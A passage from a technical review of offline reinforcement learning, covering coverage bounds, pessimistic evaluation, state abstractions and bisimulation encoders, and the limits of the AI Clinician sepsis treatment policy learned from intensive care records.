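In the proof, an analyst who has only separate steps can join them into artificial episodes that closely resemble real episodes of the copied problem. A method that needed few complete episodes would then also solve the separate-step problem with little data, which the first theorem rules out. Some problems with ordinary coverage of order $H^3$ therefore require $2^{\Omega(H)}$ complete episodes for accuracy $\varepsilon/(16H)$. The theorem excludes a general guarantee, but it does not imply that episode data are useless in a particular application, because few real processes offer an action that redraws the situation at random.

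### The matching upper bound

The same coefficient also limits how bad things can get. Jia and colleagues adapt the 2021 algorithm of Xie and Jiang, which compares the candidate functions in pairs. For each pair it groups the states on which both functions take nearly the same values, treats the groups as the states of a small table, and measures how far a candidate is from satisfying the one-step value equation in that table. It selects the candidate whose worst result over all pairings is best. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is of order $\varepsilon$ after

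$$n=O\!\left(\frac{\bar C\,H^6\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

records, where $\bar C$ is the largest aggregated coefficient over all pairs. The upper and lower bounds still differ in their powers of $H$ and $\varepsilon$, and Jia and colleagues leave open how to close the gap between $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\varepsilon^4$.

Merging can also improve coverage. If all the states in a layer have the same value and form a single block, the merged model has only one state in that layer, so poor coverage of individual states no longer matters. Discarding the value class to avoid the merger would not help. Jia and colleagues show that without a value class, evaluation can require exponentially many complete episodes even under pushforward concentrability, a condition strong enough to keep the aggregated coefficient small for every partition.

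### Lower bounds that are true but far too low

A lower bound that is guaranteed to hold and to be within $\varepsilon$ of the policy's value is also an estimate with accuracy $\varepsilon$, so the theorem applies to pessimistic methods too. For example, suppose the policy is evaluated by subtracting the penalty of Jin, Yang and Wang block by block. If the true values agree within each block, the result is a valid lower bound, but it can be too low by as much as twice the total penalty along the policy's path in the merged model. In the three-state example, that path passes through the first block at layer 20 with probability 8.6%.

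The penalty for this block falls to a tenth of its constant after about 100 logged visits with action 1. The block appears at layer 20 about once in a million logged episodes, and the logger takes action 1 on one visit in 400, so collecting 100 such visits takes about 40 billion episodes. If the log distinguished the three states, the bound would depend only on the states the policy visits at each layer. The rarest of these in the log is state 2 at layer 2, which reaches 100 visits with action 1 after about 3 million episodes.

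The standard guarantees mention only ordinary coverage because they make a further assumption. Jiang and Xie present a method that considers, for each policy in a set $\Pi$, all the candidate functions that nearly satisfy the policy's one-step equation on the data. It takes the lowest value among them as the policy's lower bound and picks the policy with the highest bound. With high probability, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of a comparison policy $\pi$ by at most a constant times

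$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $C_\pi$ is the ordinary coefficient. The result requires realizability for every policy in $\Pi$ and Bellman completeness for $\pi$, which means that the exact backup of every function in $\mathcal F$ is also in $\mathcal F$.

A class of functions that are constant on blocks fails this test in the three-state example. One such function equals 1 on the first block of the next layer and 0 on state 3. With zero rewards and no discounting, its backup under action 1 is 1 in state 1, which leads to state 2, but 0 in state 2, which leads to state 3. The class cannot contain this backup because its functions take the same value in states 1 and 2.

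In the guarantee, realizability makes the lower bounds valid, and completeness makes the comparison policy's bound tight. If the function class is realizable but incomplete, that bound may be valid but so loose that it is nearly useless, even when the ordinary coverage coefficient looks acceptable. Enlarging the class does not reliably fix this. As Jiang and Xie point out, a richer class can violate completeness more severely, because it must also contain the backup of every added function.

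### Refinements since 2025

Newer work suggests that ordinary coverage is a special case of coverage in a merged model. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) study values that are linear in a known list of features. They find the best linear prediction of the next step's features from the current ones, follow the policy through these predictions, and compare the features it accumulates with those in the data. If the features only indicate the block and the action, the comparison gives the aggregated coefficient, with a mean square in place of the maximum ratio. Under Bellman completeness, the linear predictions are exact, and the coefficient becomes the usual one for linear problems, computed from the true transitions. With a fixed set of suitable features, the number of records needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for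 large samples, instead of $1/\varepsilon^4$.

Stronger assumptions about values can also make complete episodes useful again. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that they are enough for efficient evaluation under ordinary coverage and linear $q^\pi$-realizability, which means that the action values of every policy are linear in known features. Linearity for the evaluated policy alone would not be enough, because the hard problems of Jia and colleagues already satisfy it. Those problems have only two candidate functions, and using both as features makes the correct one linear.

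Even completeness can fail to help when learning a policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) considers value classes that contain the optimal action values $Q^*$ but not necessarily the values of other policies. In its construction, the first action leads to one of two large groups of states, A or B. Every state in both groups has optimal value 1, so the value class does not distinguish them. From group B, the only final action that appears in the log gives a reward of 1. From group A, that action gives 0, and of the two actions never logged, one gives 1 and the other gives −2. The learner should aim for B, where the log contains a good action, but has to find out which first action leads there.

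One way to identify the right first action is to detect its higher average reward, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ records when the difference is $\Delta$. Another is to find the same state both among the results of first actions and among the records of what follows, which takes about $\sqrt{|\mathcal S|}$ records for $|\mathcal S|$ states. With $\Delta=0.01$ and 100 million states, either method needs on the order of 10,000 records. This number grows without limit as $\Delta$ shrinks and the groups get larger, although the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy stays at 2. A version of the example with complete episodes as data also requires exponentially many episodes when $\Delta$ is small enough and the groups are large enough.

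Liu and colleagues also show that the outcome depends on what a method is pessimistic about. Suppose the data leave two possibilities for a single decision. Either action x gives a reward of 1 and action y gives 0, or x gives 0.49 and y gives 0.51. Some methods based on $Q^*$ assume the possibility whose best reward is lower, which is the second, and therefore choose y. If the first possibility is true, they lose 1. Robust MDPs compare the worst case of each action, so they choose x and lose at most 0.02.

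## Learned representations that merge different situations

When observations are camera images or long lists of measurements, analysts usually train a neural network, called an encoder, rather than choosing by hand which situations to treat alike. The encoder turns each observation into a short vector, and the learner estimates values from these vectors. Clinical studies often use clustering for the same purpose. An encoder is a state abstraction, a map $\phi$ from detailed situations to coarser descriptions. Its output may not be a state even when its input is one, because training can discard a detail that affects what happens next. This problem is separate from aggregated coverage, which can ruin an estimate even when the merged situations have equal values.

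### What merged situations can have in common

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified abstractions by what the merged situations must share. The strictest kind, bisimulation, merges situations only if, for every action, they give the same reward and the same probability of reaching each merged group. Looser kinds preserve only values or best actions, so they allow more merging. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises how each kind affects planning and Q-learning.

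| Merged situations share | Planning in the merged model | Q-learning on the merged descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups, for every action | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal policy | Optimal policy, but the values may never settle unless the exploring policy is fixed |
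| Only the best action | Possibly a suboptimal policy | Possibly a suboptimal policy |

Their grid world illustrates the lower rows. Each situation consists of a color, a counter and two coordinates, and one action changes the color with a penalty that depends on the current color. An abstraction that preserves all optimal action values must keep the color, because that action's value depends on it. An abstraction that preserves the best action and its value can drop the color and keep the two coordinates. An abstraction that preserves only the best action keeps a single coordinate, and planning with this abstraction gives a suboptimal policy.

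### Equal optimal values without a transition kernel

These results are about optimal policies. A pessimistic learner often chooses another policy because the logged data do not cover the optimal one. In that case, equal optimal values do not guarantee that states are safe to merge.

A constructed three-step example shows why. Going left gives no reward and leads to situation A, while going right gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to B. A always leads to C, and B to D. At C and D the agent chooses between a bold action, which earns a reward of 1 in both places, and a safe action, which earns 0.5 at C and 0.2 at D. A and B both have an optimal value of 1, so an encoder that merges them into x preserves the optimal action values exactly. But x has no transition kernel, because C follows x with probability 1 after going left and 0 after going right.

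Suppose the logger went left in 80% of episodes, tried both actions at C, and took only the safe action at D. With unlimited data, x appears to lead to C with probability 0.8. The pessimistic learner chooses the bold action at C and the safe one at D, because an action that never occurs in the log gets a score of zero. Its lower bound at x is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so it values left at 0.84 and right at 0.94. It goes right and earns 0.3. If the representation had kept A and B apart, the learner would have computed correct bounds of 1 for left and 0.3 for right.

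An ambiguity set that shrinks around 0.8 excludes both true probabilities, and no single value would be correct for both situations. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a similar example with five states. It therefore defines a family of merged models for each abstraction, one for every way of weighting the merged situations.

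Under exact bisimulation all these weightings give the same model, but exact bisimulation is rare. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow merged situations to differ by up to $\eta$ in their rewards and in their probabilities of reaching each group. They show that records collected through such an abstraction may not be independent, because the situation behind one visit to x can depend on where the previous visit led. The usual accuracy theorems for observed frequencies assume independence, so they use martingale inequalities instead, which allow each record to depend on earlier ones. The frequencies still approach the visit-weighted average.

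If merged situations differ by at most $\eta$, each is within $\eta$ of their average, so a pessimistic learner could add $\eta$ to the ordinary sampling margin. This would satisfy the covering condition. But $\eta$ has to be small to guarantee that planning works well. With ten groups and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound that Starre and colleagues cite for the loss from planning in a merged model is $1{,}820\,\eta$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's discounted return can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only for $\eta$ below about 0.0055.

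### How training on a log produces mergers

Bisimulation metrics replace the yes-or-no condition with a distance that an encoder can learn. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study two methods, MICo and SimSR, that are based on the equation

$$G(s_i,s_j)=\big|r^{\pi}_{s_i}-r^{\pi}_{s_j}\big|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[G(s_i',s_j')\big].$$

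Here $r^\pi_s$ is the average reward in $s$ when policy $\pi$ chooses the action, and $s_i'$ and $s_j'$ are next situations drawn independently under $\pi$. Training adjusts the encoder until the distances between its vectors approximately satisfy the equation.

In offline training, $\pi$ is the logging policy, so the distance depends on the logger's choices. If the logger in the three-step example had always chosen the bold action, A and B would be at distance zero, although a policy that chooses the safe action earns 0.5 after one and 0.2 after the other. Averaging over actions can even put two situations at distance zero when their best actions are opposite. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0 in one situation, the rewards are reversed in the other, and the episode then ends. If the logger chooses each action with equal probability, the average reward is 0.5 in both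 situations, so the distance between them is zero.

Missing transitions also cause a problem. Zang and colleagues consider two logged situations with zero reward, where no logged transition starts from either one's successor. The equation holds exactly on the logged data if the encoder places the two situations any distance $C$ apart and their successors $C/\gamma$ apart, so equivalent situations can end up far apart. The opposite error is also possible, because setting both distances to zero satisfies the equation even if the successors would later earn very different rewards.

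When rewards are rare, the reward term is zero for most pairs, and an encoder can nearly satisfy the equation by mapping everything to almost the same point. Removing rewards from the objective does not solve this. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) points out that an encoder trained only to make its next output predictable can succeed by giving every observation the same vector.

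A competent data-collecting policy can also make an important detail look redundant. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a corridor where the agent must collect a key at one end and then open a door at the other. Episodes start near the key, so an agent following the best policy always has the key by the time it reaches the far part of the corridor. Location alone then predicts the reward, and the network may learn to ignore the key. If it does, and an episode starts beside the door, the agent tries to open the door without the key.

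In three simple environments, Suau found that agents trained on action values failed when they left their usual paths. Agents trained on advantages, which subtract the average value of all situations with the same representation, performed well because the subtraction gives rare cases more weight. But if a log comes from a policy that always fetches the key first, it contains no cases of an agent at the door without the key, and reweighting cannot supply them.

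### Training windows that end too early

Offline learners often train on short segments of episodes because long ones make learning unstable. In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove that using short segments can make the best action impossible to identify. In their construction, action L leads into a chain of situations $u_1,\dots,u_{H+1}$, and action R leads into a chain $v_1,\dots,v_{H+1}$. The only reward is a 1 at the end of the $u$ chain. The encoder gives $u_t$ and $v_t$ the same vector for every $t\le H$. The training segments start after the first action and stop before the last situation in the chain, where the vectors differ.

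The proposition is that L and R produce identical distributions over these windows. A learner that relies on the windows alone therefore cannot be sure of choosing L, even with unlimited data and a perfect function approximator. Pessimism does not help, because a penalty computed from identical windows is the same for both actions.

The result follows almost directly from the setup, since the windows contain neither the choice nor its outcome. A pessimistic learner's lower bound would still hold here, because its data contain only zero rewards and zero is a true lower bound for both actions. The bound can fail in a more realistic setup where the windows slide over the whole episode. Early windows link the first action to the merged vectors, and late windows link the merged vectors to the outcome, but no window contains both the action and the outcome. If the logger chose L and R equally often,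 one-step backups assign 0.5 to each, although R is worth 0.

In another of Nidadala and Guthi's examples, the failure occurs without an encoder merging any situations. A greedy action gives a reward of 1 at each of $H+1$ steps, but taking it even once leads to a final penalty of $M$. With $H=10$ and $M=100$, always taking the greedy action appears to return 11 if the calculation stops before the penalty, but the full return is −89. Never taking it returns 0.

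Nidadala and Guthi call a problem $H$-sufficient if every policy that produces the same windows as the optimal policy also has the same full return. An analyst cannot establish this from the windows alone, because the returns may differ only in what happens beyond them. The analyst also needs some complete episodes or outside knowledge of how long consequences take to appear.

### Bisimulation encoders on offline benchmarks

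Earlier studies had found that bisimulation-based encoders performed much worse than other pretrained encoders on offline tasks. Zang and colleagues tried two changes, the first of which rescales rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, the distances in the equation can reach 100 times the range of the rewards, but SimSR's cosine-based distance between vectors cannot exceed 1. Multiplying the reward term by $1-\gamma$ puts the two distances on the same scale.

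The second change uses an expectile loss, which penalises distances that are too small more heavily than those that are too large. The encoder therefore tends to keep situations apart when the data are ambiguous.

Zang and colleagues first tested the changes on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets, using three simulated robots with four datasets each. They trained the encoder for 100,000 steps, froze it, and passed its vectors to TD3BC, a standard offline algorithm. Over ten random seeds, SimSR failed on almost every dataset without reward scaling. With scaling, it roughly matched the TD3BC baseline, and the expectile loss improved its performance further.

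They then used camera images from V-D4RL, where the encoder has more to compress. The table shows average returns over three seeds, with the best result among four other encoders (CURL, DRIML, HOMER and an inverse model) for comparison.

| Dataset | SimSR | SimSR with both changes | Best of four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 391 | 491 | 524 |
| Walker, medium | 443 | 480 | 452 |
| Cheetah, medium-replay | 374 | 462 | 395 |
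| Walker, medium-replay | 197 | 240 | 283 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 360 | 547 | 403 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 755 | 845 | 781 |
| Cheetah, expert | 409 | 454 | 310 |
| Walker, expert | 578 | 580 | 850 |

The changes clearly help SimSR, and the expectile loss alone improved MICo on seven of the eight datasets. But a higher return does not show that the vectors are states or that a lower bound computed from them is true. The theoretical guarantee in the same work is weak at these settings. If an encoder merges situations within distance $\omega$ of each other, the error in the values is at most $(2\omega+\hat\Delta)/(c_r(1-\gamma))$, where $\hat\Delta$ is the error in the learned distances and $c_r$ is the factor on rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_r=0.01$, this is 10,000 times $2\omega+\hat\Delta$. Values cannot exceed 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even with perfectly learned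 distances, the bound is informative only if $\omega$ is below 0.005. The bound also applies only to the policy that defines the distance, which in offline learning is the policy that collected the data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later changed the metric itself in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the original reward gap is too imprecise to represent some situations, and that fixed weights on rewards and successors do not suit every task or stage of training. Their version adds a measure for state-action pairs, which can separate cases that look the same when averaged over actions, and adapts the weights during training. They report good results on two control benchmarks, DeepMind Control and Meta-World.

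*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) shows that the original bisimulation metric, which considers all actions, equals the optimal value of a specially constructed robust MDP. Algorithms for robust MDPs can therefore compute the metric, and in the paper's experiments robust policy iteration was more efficient than the standard method. The computation requires the true transition probabilities, so it does not correct distances learned from an incomplete log.

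### Ensembles with a shared encoder

Many offline methods train several models and subtract a penalty from the reward where their predictions disagree. For image data, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (2020) uses one encoder and an ensemble of transition models that work on its output. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) attaches several prediction heads to one recurrent network. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds a separate ensemble of predictors to a single world model. These methods avoid an ensemble of whole world models partly because it would take more computation, and partly because its members would have to predict vectors that keep changing during training.

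Disagreement of this kind cannot reveal a merger in the shared encoder. All members receive the same vector for the merged situations and learn from the same mixture of outcomes, so they converge to the same average. In the earlier two-step example, x always gives a reward of 0 after going left and 1 after going right, but 80% of the logged visits followed going right, so every member estimates the probability of reward at about 0.8. If each member trains on its own random resample of 10,000 logged visits, their estimates vary with a standard deviation of about 0.004. For an agent that went left, the true probability is 0, so the estimate is wrong by about 0.8, or 200 times that standard deviation.

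The merger does increase the noise that each ensemble member predicts. The reward at x appears random, with a standard deviation of 0.4, although the first action determines it. Penalising predicted noise would therefore lower the estimate at x, but it would also penalise real randomness.

A direct test would deliberately merge known situations and measure whether disagreement rises there. The closest experiment compares ensembles that share network weights with fully separate networks. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) train separate value networks and subtract the standard deviation of their estimates. Ensembles with shared weights, which need less computation, were competitive with this method on easier tasks but could not match it on difficult maze tasks.

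Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that training all ensemble members towards the same pessimistic target, a common practice, can raise some of the estimates it is meant to lower. This happened in 221 of 1,000 simulated cases. These experiments show that independence between members matters, but they do not isolate the effect of merged situations. Separate encoders would reveal a merger only if they merged different situations, and encoders trained with the same loss on the same short windows may well merge the same ones.

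### Training encoders to keep the Markov property

Allen and colleagues attack the merger itself. They prove that an abstraction keeps the Markov property if two conditions hold at every step for every policy that acts on the encoder's output. Write $x$ and $x'$ for consecutive observations and $z$ and $z'$ for their vectors. The first condition requires the vectors to reveal as much about the action taken in between as the observations do:

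$$\Pr(a\mid z',z)=\Pr(a\mid x',x).$$

The second compares how likely a next observation is after $z$ with how likely it is overall, and requires the same ratio for its vector:

$$\frac{\Pr(z'\mid z)}{\Pr(z')}=\frac{\Pr(x'\mid z)}{\Pr(x')}.$$

In training, one network predicts the action from two consecutive vectors, and another classifies whether two vectors come from consecutive observations or a random pairing. The encoder learns to make both tasks easier. This requires no rewards or prediction of future images. If the encoder mapped everything to one point, both networks would perform badly.

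The first condition alone does not guarantee a Markov representation. Allen and colleagues give a four-state example in which every transition identifies the action, both before and after two of the states are merged, yet the merged description is not Markov. After the merger, the probability of returning to the first description is 0.5 given only the current description and action, but 1 given the previous step as well.

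Allen and colleagues tested the method offline on a 6 × 6 grid where the agent saw only noisy images. They trained the encoder on random exploration without rewards, then froze it and trained an agent on its output. Over 300 seeds, the agent did as well as one given the true coordinates. An encoder trained only to predict actions performed about equally well, so this experiment does not show that the second condition was needed. In online tests on DeepMind Control, adding the full objective to a strong image-based method sped up learning in four tasks and slowed it in one, usually with the same final performance.

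The conditions are hard to verify offline. The theorem requires them to hold for all policies that act on the encoder's output, but logged data usually come from only one or a few policies. If the policy that collected the data chose actions deterministically from the encoder's output, the first condition holds automatically and provides no training signal for the encoder. The method can prevent the encoder from discarding information, but it assumes that each observation identifies the underlying state, so it cannot recover information missing from the observations.

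*Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (2025) adds a codebook to the objective of Allen and colleagues, so that each observation maps to one of a limited number of codes (50 to 500 in its demonstration). Vereecken and colleagues instead build descriptions from predictions of future outcomes and use them to transfer skills between tasks. They prove that the transferred policy is optimal in problems where a fixed plan does as well as a policy that reacts to the state.

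When a single observation does not fully capture the state, the encoder needs information from earlier steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose camera image does not show its velocity, and suggests adding recent images, a velocity estimate or a recurrent memory. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the two standard approaches. Frame stacking, which many Atari agents use, combines the last few observations, while a recurrent network updates an internal summary at each step.

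Frame stacking works when the missing information appears in the last few frames, as velocity does. In the four-state example, no fixed number of frames suffices, because the agent can repeat an action indefinitely and telling the merged states apart still depends on where it came from. A recurrent network could retain that information, but only if training favors doing so. If the training windows are too short to contain both the early event and its consequence, nothing in training favors keeping the event in memory. Longer windows can fix this, but they leave fewer logged examples per history.

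## Sepsis treatment learned from intensive care records

Hospital records combine the problems of coarse descriptions and forgotten history. The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from them is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Doctors use both to support the patient's blood pressure, but too much of either can do harm, and doctors disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start vasopressors.

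### Building the AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system trained on MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital, and tested on eRI, a Philips database that covers intensive care units across the United States. After exclusions, 17,083 admissions remained from MIMIC-III and 79,073 from eRI. Each admission contributed up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis, divided into four-hour steps. The 48 variables included vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and vasopressors received.

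A clustering algorithm then sorted the four-hour records into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group served as a state, and two further states represented death and discharge. For each of the two drugs, the system could choose no dose or one of four dose ranges, giving 25 combinations. The only reward came at the end of a patient's record and was +100 for survival or −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities by counting transitions in 80% of the MIMIC-III data, then solved the resulting MDP.

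They repeated this with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on its estimated value in the remaining 20% of the data. This policy's median estimated value on eRI was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' policy. On average, the AI policy recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and patients would have been on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

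A rule of thumb from Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, helps to interpret these values. Their co-authors include Komorowski, Celi and Faisal from the AI Clinician team. If a fraction $m$ of patients die and records last $T$ steps on average, then

$$V\approx\gamma^{T}(100-200m).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and the average MIMIC-III record length of 14.4 steps, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of eRI patients who died in hospital. A value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. The conversion is rough because eRI records may differ in length, but taken literally, the estimate implies that the policy would prevent about nine in ten deaths.

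### What a cluster leaves out

Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that their data only partially represent a patient's physiological state and that a POMDP could describe the disease, but they used an MDP as an approximation. The clustering then discards some of the information in the data, including the course of the illness.

In a constructed example, a cluster contains equal numbers of recovering and deteriorating patients with the same current blood pressure. A vasopressor raises the survival of deteriorating patients from 60% to 70%, while 95% of recovering patients survive with or without it. Doctors can tell which patients are deteriorating, and they give the drug to 80% of them and to 20% of the recovering patients. In the log, 75% of treated patients and 88% of untreated patients survive. The drug therefore appears to lower survival by 13 percentage points, although giving it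 to everyone in the cluster would raise survival by 5 points compared with giving it to no one. With 10,000 patients, the standard error of each survival rate is below one point, so a penalty based on counts would hardly change the comparison.

Earlier doses can bias the estimate in the other direction. Another litre of fluid may help a patient who has had little but harm one who has already had six. If doctors usually stop before the seventh litre, most of the extra litres in the log went to patients who could tolerate them, and fluid looks safe for the whole cluster. The 48 variables include fluid balance, so the clusters retain some of this information, but otherwise similar patients can share a cluster despite very different totals. According to Gottesman and colleagues, the clinical problem determines whether predicting the response to a vasopressor requires the last dose, the cumulative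 dose or every dose. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warn that the AI Clinician could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor doses, contrary to usual practice, because it ignores previous states.

A longer history would help with both problems, but it can't supply information that nobody recorded. Habli and colleagues give the example of insensible fluid losses, which electronic records cannot capture. The system might therefore recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much. If doctors withhold fluid from such patients, the log will also make fluid look safer than it is.

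Komorowski and colleagues dealt with one unrecorded factor, the decision to stop trying to save a patient. They excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point. Otherwise, treatment choices that no longer aimed at survival would have distorted the policy. But the rule removes only patients who died, so it may also remove deaths caused by stopping vasopressors too early, which would make stopping look safer.

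### Checks that a merged model can pass

Komorowski and colleagues checked the Markov property by measuring how long patients stayed in each state. In a Markov model, the probability of staying is the same at every step, so the number of patients who remain should decay exponentially. They found a good fit for nearly all states. However, this check does not cover where patients go next, or whether that depends on earlier doses. The merged observation x in the left/right example would pass, because every episode leaves x after one step, however it got there.

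Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reported another check in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, their reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues. They simulated 2.5 million patient trajectories from the model under the clinicians' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%, and the average trajectory lasted 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This is good evidence that the model describes existing practice, but much weaker evidence about a policy that departs from it, because the left/right model also reproduced the logger's average return exactly and was wrong about both alternatives.

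The 2018 study also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations and rose as the gap between given and recommended doses widened. Gottesman and colleagues plotted the same relationship for a policy they had learned themselves, for random treatment and for no treatment. All three gave the same U-shaped curve, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. The gap mostly measures how much the patient received, because the recommended doses are close to zero on the scale of the plots except in the highest range. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. The 2019 reply adds that the original plot averaged the gap over each patient's stay, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

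### How few patients the evaluation uses

The value of 84.5 came from weighted importance sampling, which gives most weight to patients whose recorded doses match the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues examined the weights for their own policy, which used 750 clusters and assigned one action to each. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step. Those patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action matched only 167 patients.

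One of the estimators they tried also ranked never treating anyone above every other policy. To evaluate that policy, it could use only patients who had received neither drug, and those patients were at lower risk to begin with. Jeter and colleagues raised a similar objection to the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this bias cannot explain their policy's high value, because the policy recommends more vasopressors than clinicians give. Their reply answers the simplest version of the objection, but the recommended doses may still have gone to patients who differed from others in the same cluster. In the constructed example, reweighting by cluster would leave the misleading survival rates of 75% and 88% unchanged.

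In evaluating the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues gave the recommended action a probability of 99% and the other 24 actions a total of 1%, so patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation were not discarded completely. If the 1% is divided equally, a single mismatch makes a patient's record almost 2,400 times less likely under the policy than a match would, so a few closely matching patients can still dominate the estimate.

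### Recommendations from other clusterings and from histories

Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the recommendations depend on the clustering. They learned a policy from 100 clusters, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on 26% (±5 points) of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14% (±2 points). Two policies that chose uniformly at random among 25 actions would agree 4% of the time.

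Low agreement means that a specific recommendation can depend heavily on an arbitrary technical choice. It does not prove that the advice is harmful, because several doses may be about equally good for a patient. Gottesman and colleagues tested their own models, not the published AI Clinician. For that system, Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' policy from 500 different clusterings. The AI policy's lower confidence bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of cases.

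In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) shortened the time step to one hour and chose among 950 clusterings, preferring those whose states had similar values in both halves of the data. They learned a policy for 600 states in a simulator built from the training patients and tested it in another built from the test patients.

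| Survival measured at | Simulator | Recovery under clinicians' policy | Recovery under learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Training | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| 90 days | Test | 85.4% | 88.8% |
| 28 days | Training | 89.6% | 99.95% |
| 28 days | Test | 89.6% | 87.1% |

Most of the apparent benefit disappears in the test simulator, and the learned policy does worse than the clinicians on 28-day survival. Even the test results may be too favourable, because both simulators use the same clusters and would share any bias from grouping different patients together.

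*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) replaced the clusters with a summary of the patient's history, using a recurrent network trained on past observations and doses. Three intensive care consultants reviewed ten patient trajectories and entered the doses they would give and how uncertain they were, without acting on any patient. On average, the history-based system's vasopressor doses fell within the acceptable range of 64% of the consultants, compared with 47% for the AI Clinician's model and 70% for the doses in the original records. For fluids, the two systems were almost equal, at 64% and 62%. The sample is tiny, and the newer system also used continuous doses and a different learning algorithm, so history may not explain the whole difference.

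In *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a more controlled comparison using data from 19,418 MIMIC-III patients. They trained six recurrent encoders and one non-recurrent encoder to predict the next set of measurements. They then used the same algorithm to learn a treatment policy from each encoder's output, and estimated the policies' values by weighted importance sampling. The table shows each encoder's lowest prediction error and how its best policy compared with the non-recurrent encoder's.

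| Encoder | Mean squared prediction error | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recurrent autoencoder | 0.480 | Baseline |
| Basic recurrent network | 0.466 | Higher |
| Approximate information state | 0.468 | Higher |
| Neural controlled differential equation | 0.489 | Much higher |
| Decoupled dynamics module | 0.465 | Lower |
| ODE-RNN | 0.470 | Lower |
| Deep signature transform | 0.586 | Lower |

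The basic recurrent network reduced prediction error by about 3%, which suggests the past adds some information to the current measurements. But better prediction did not reliably lead to a better policy. The encoder with the highest policy value predicted slightly worse than the non-recurrent one, and the most accurate encoder produced a worse policy. Killian and colleagues suggest the dataset may have been too limited for the more complex methods.

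To calculate the weights for the value estimates, Killian and colleagues used a small neural network to estimate the clinicians' policy from the current observation alone. If clinicians also considered how a patient had changed, the weights are wrong, even for evaluating policies that use history.

### What pessimism can add

Gottesman and colleagues found that a standard learning method tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had almost no data, looked better. A pessimistic method would avoid this error by giving rarely tried treatments a low score.

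As a simple safeguard of this kind, the AI Clinician ignores transitions that occurred fewer than five times. According to the 2019 reply, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. Killian and colleagues used batch-constrained Q-learning, which excludes actions that are too rare in the data.

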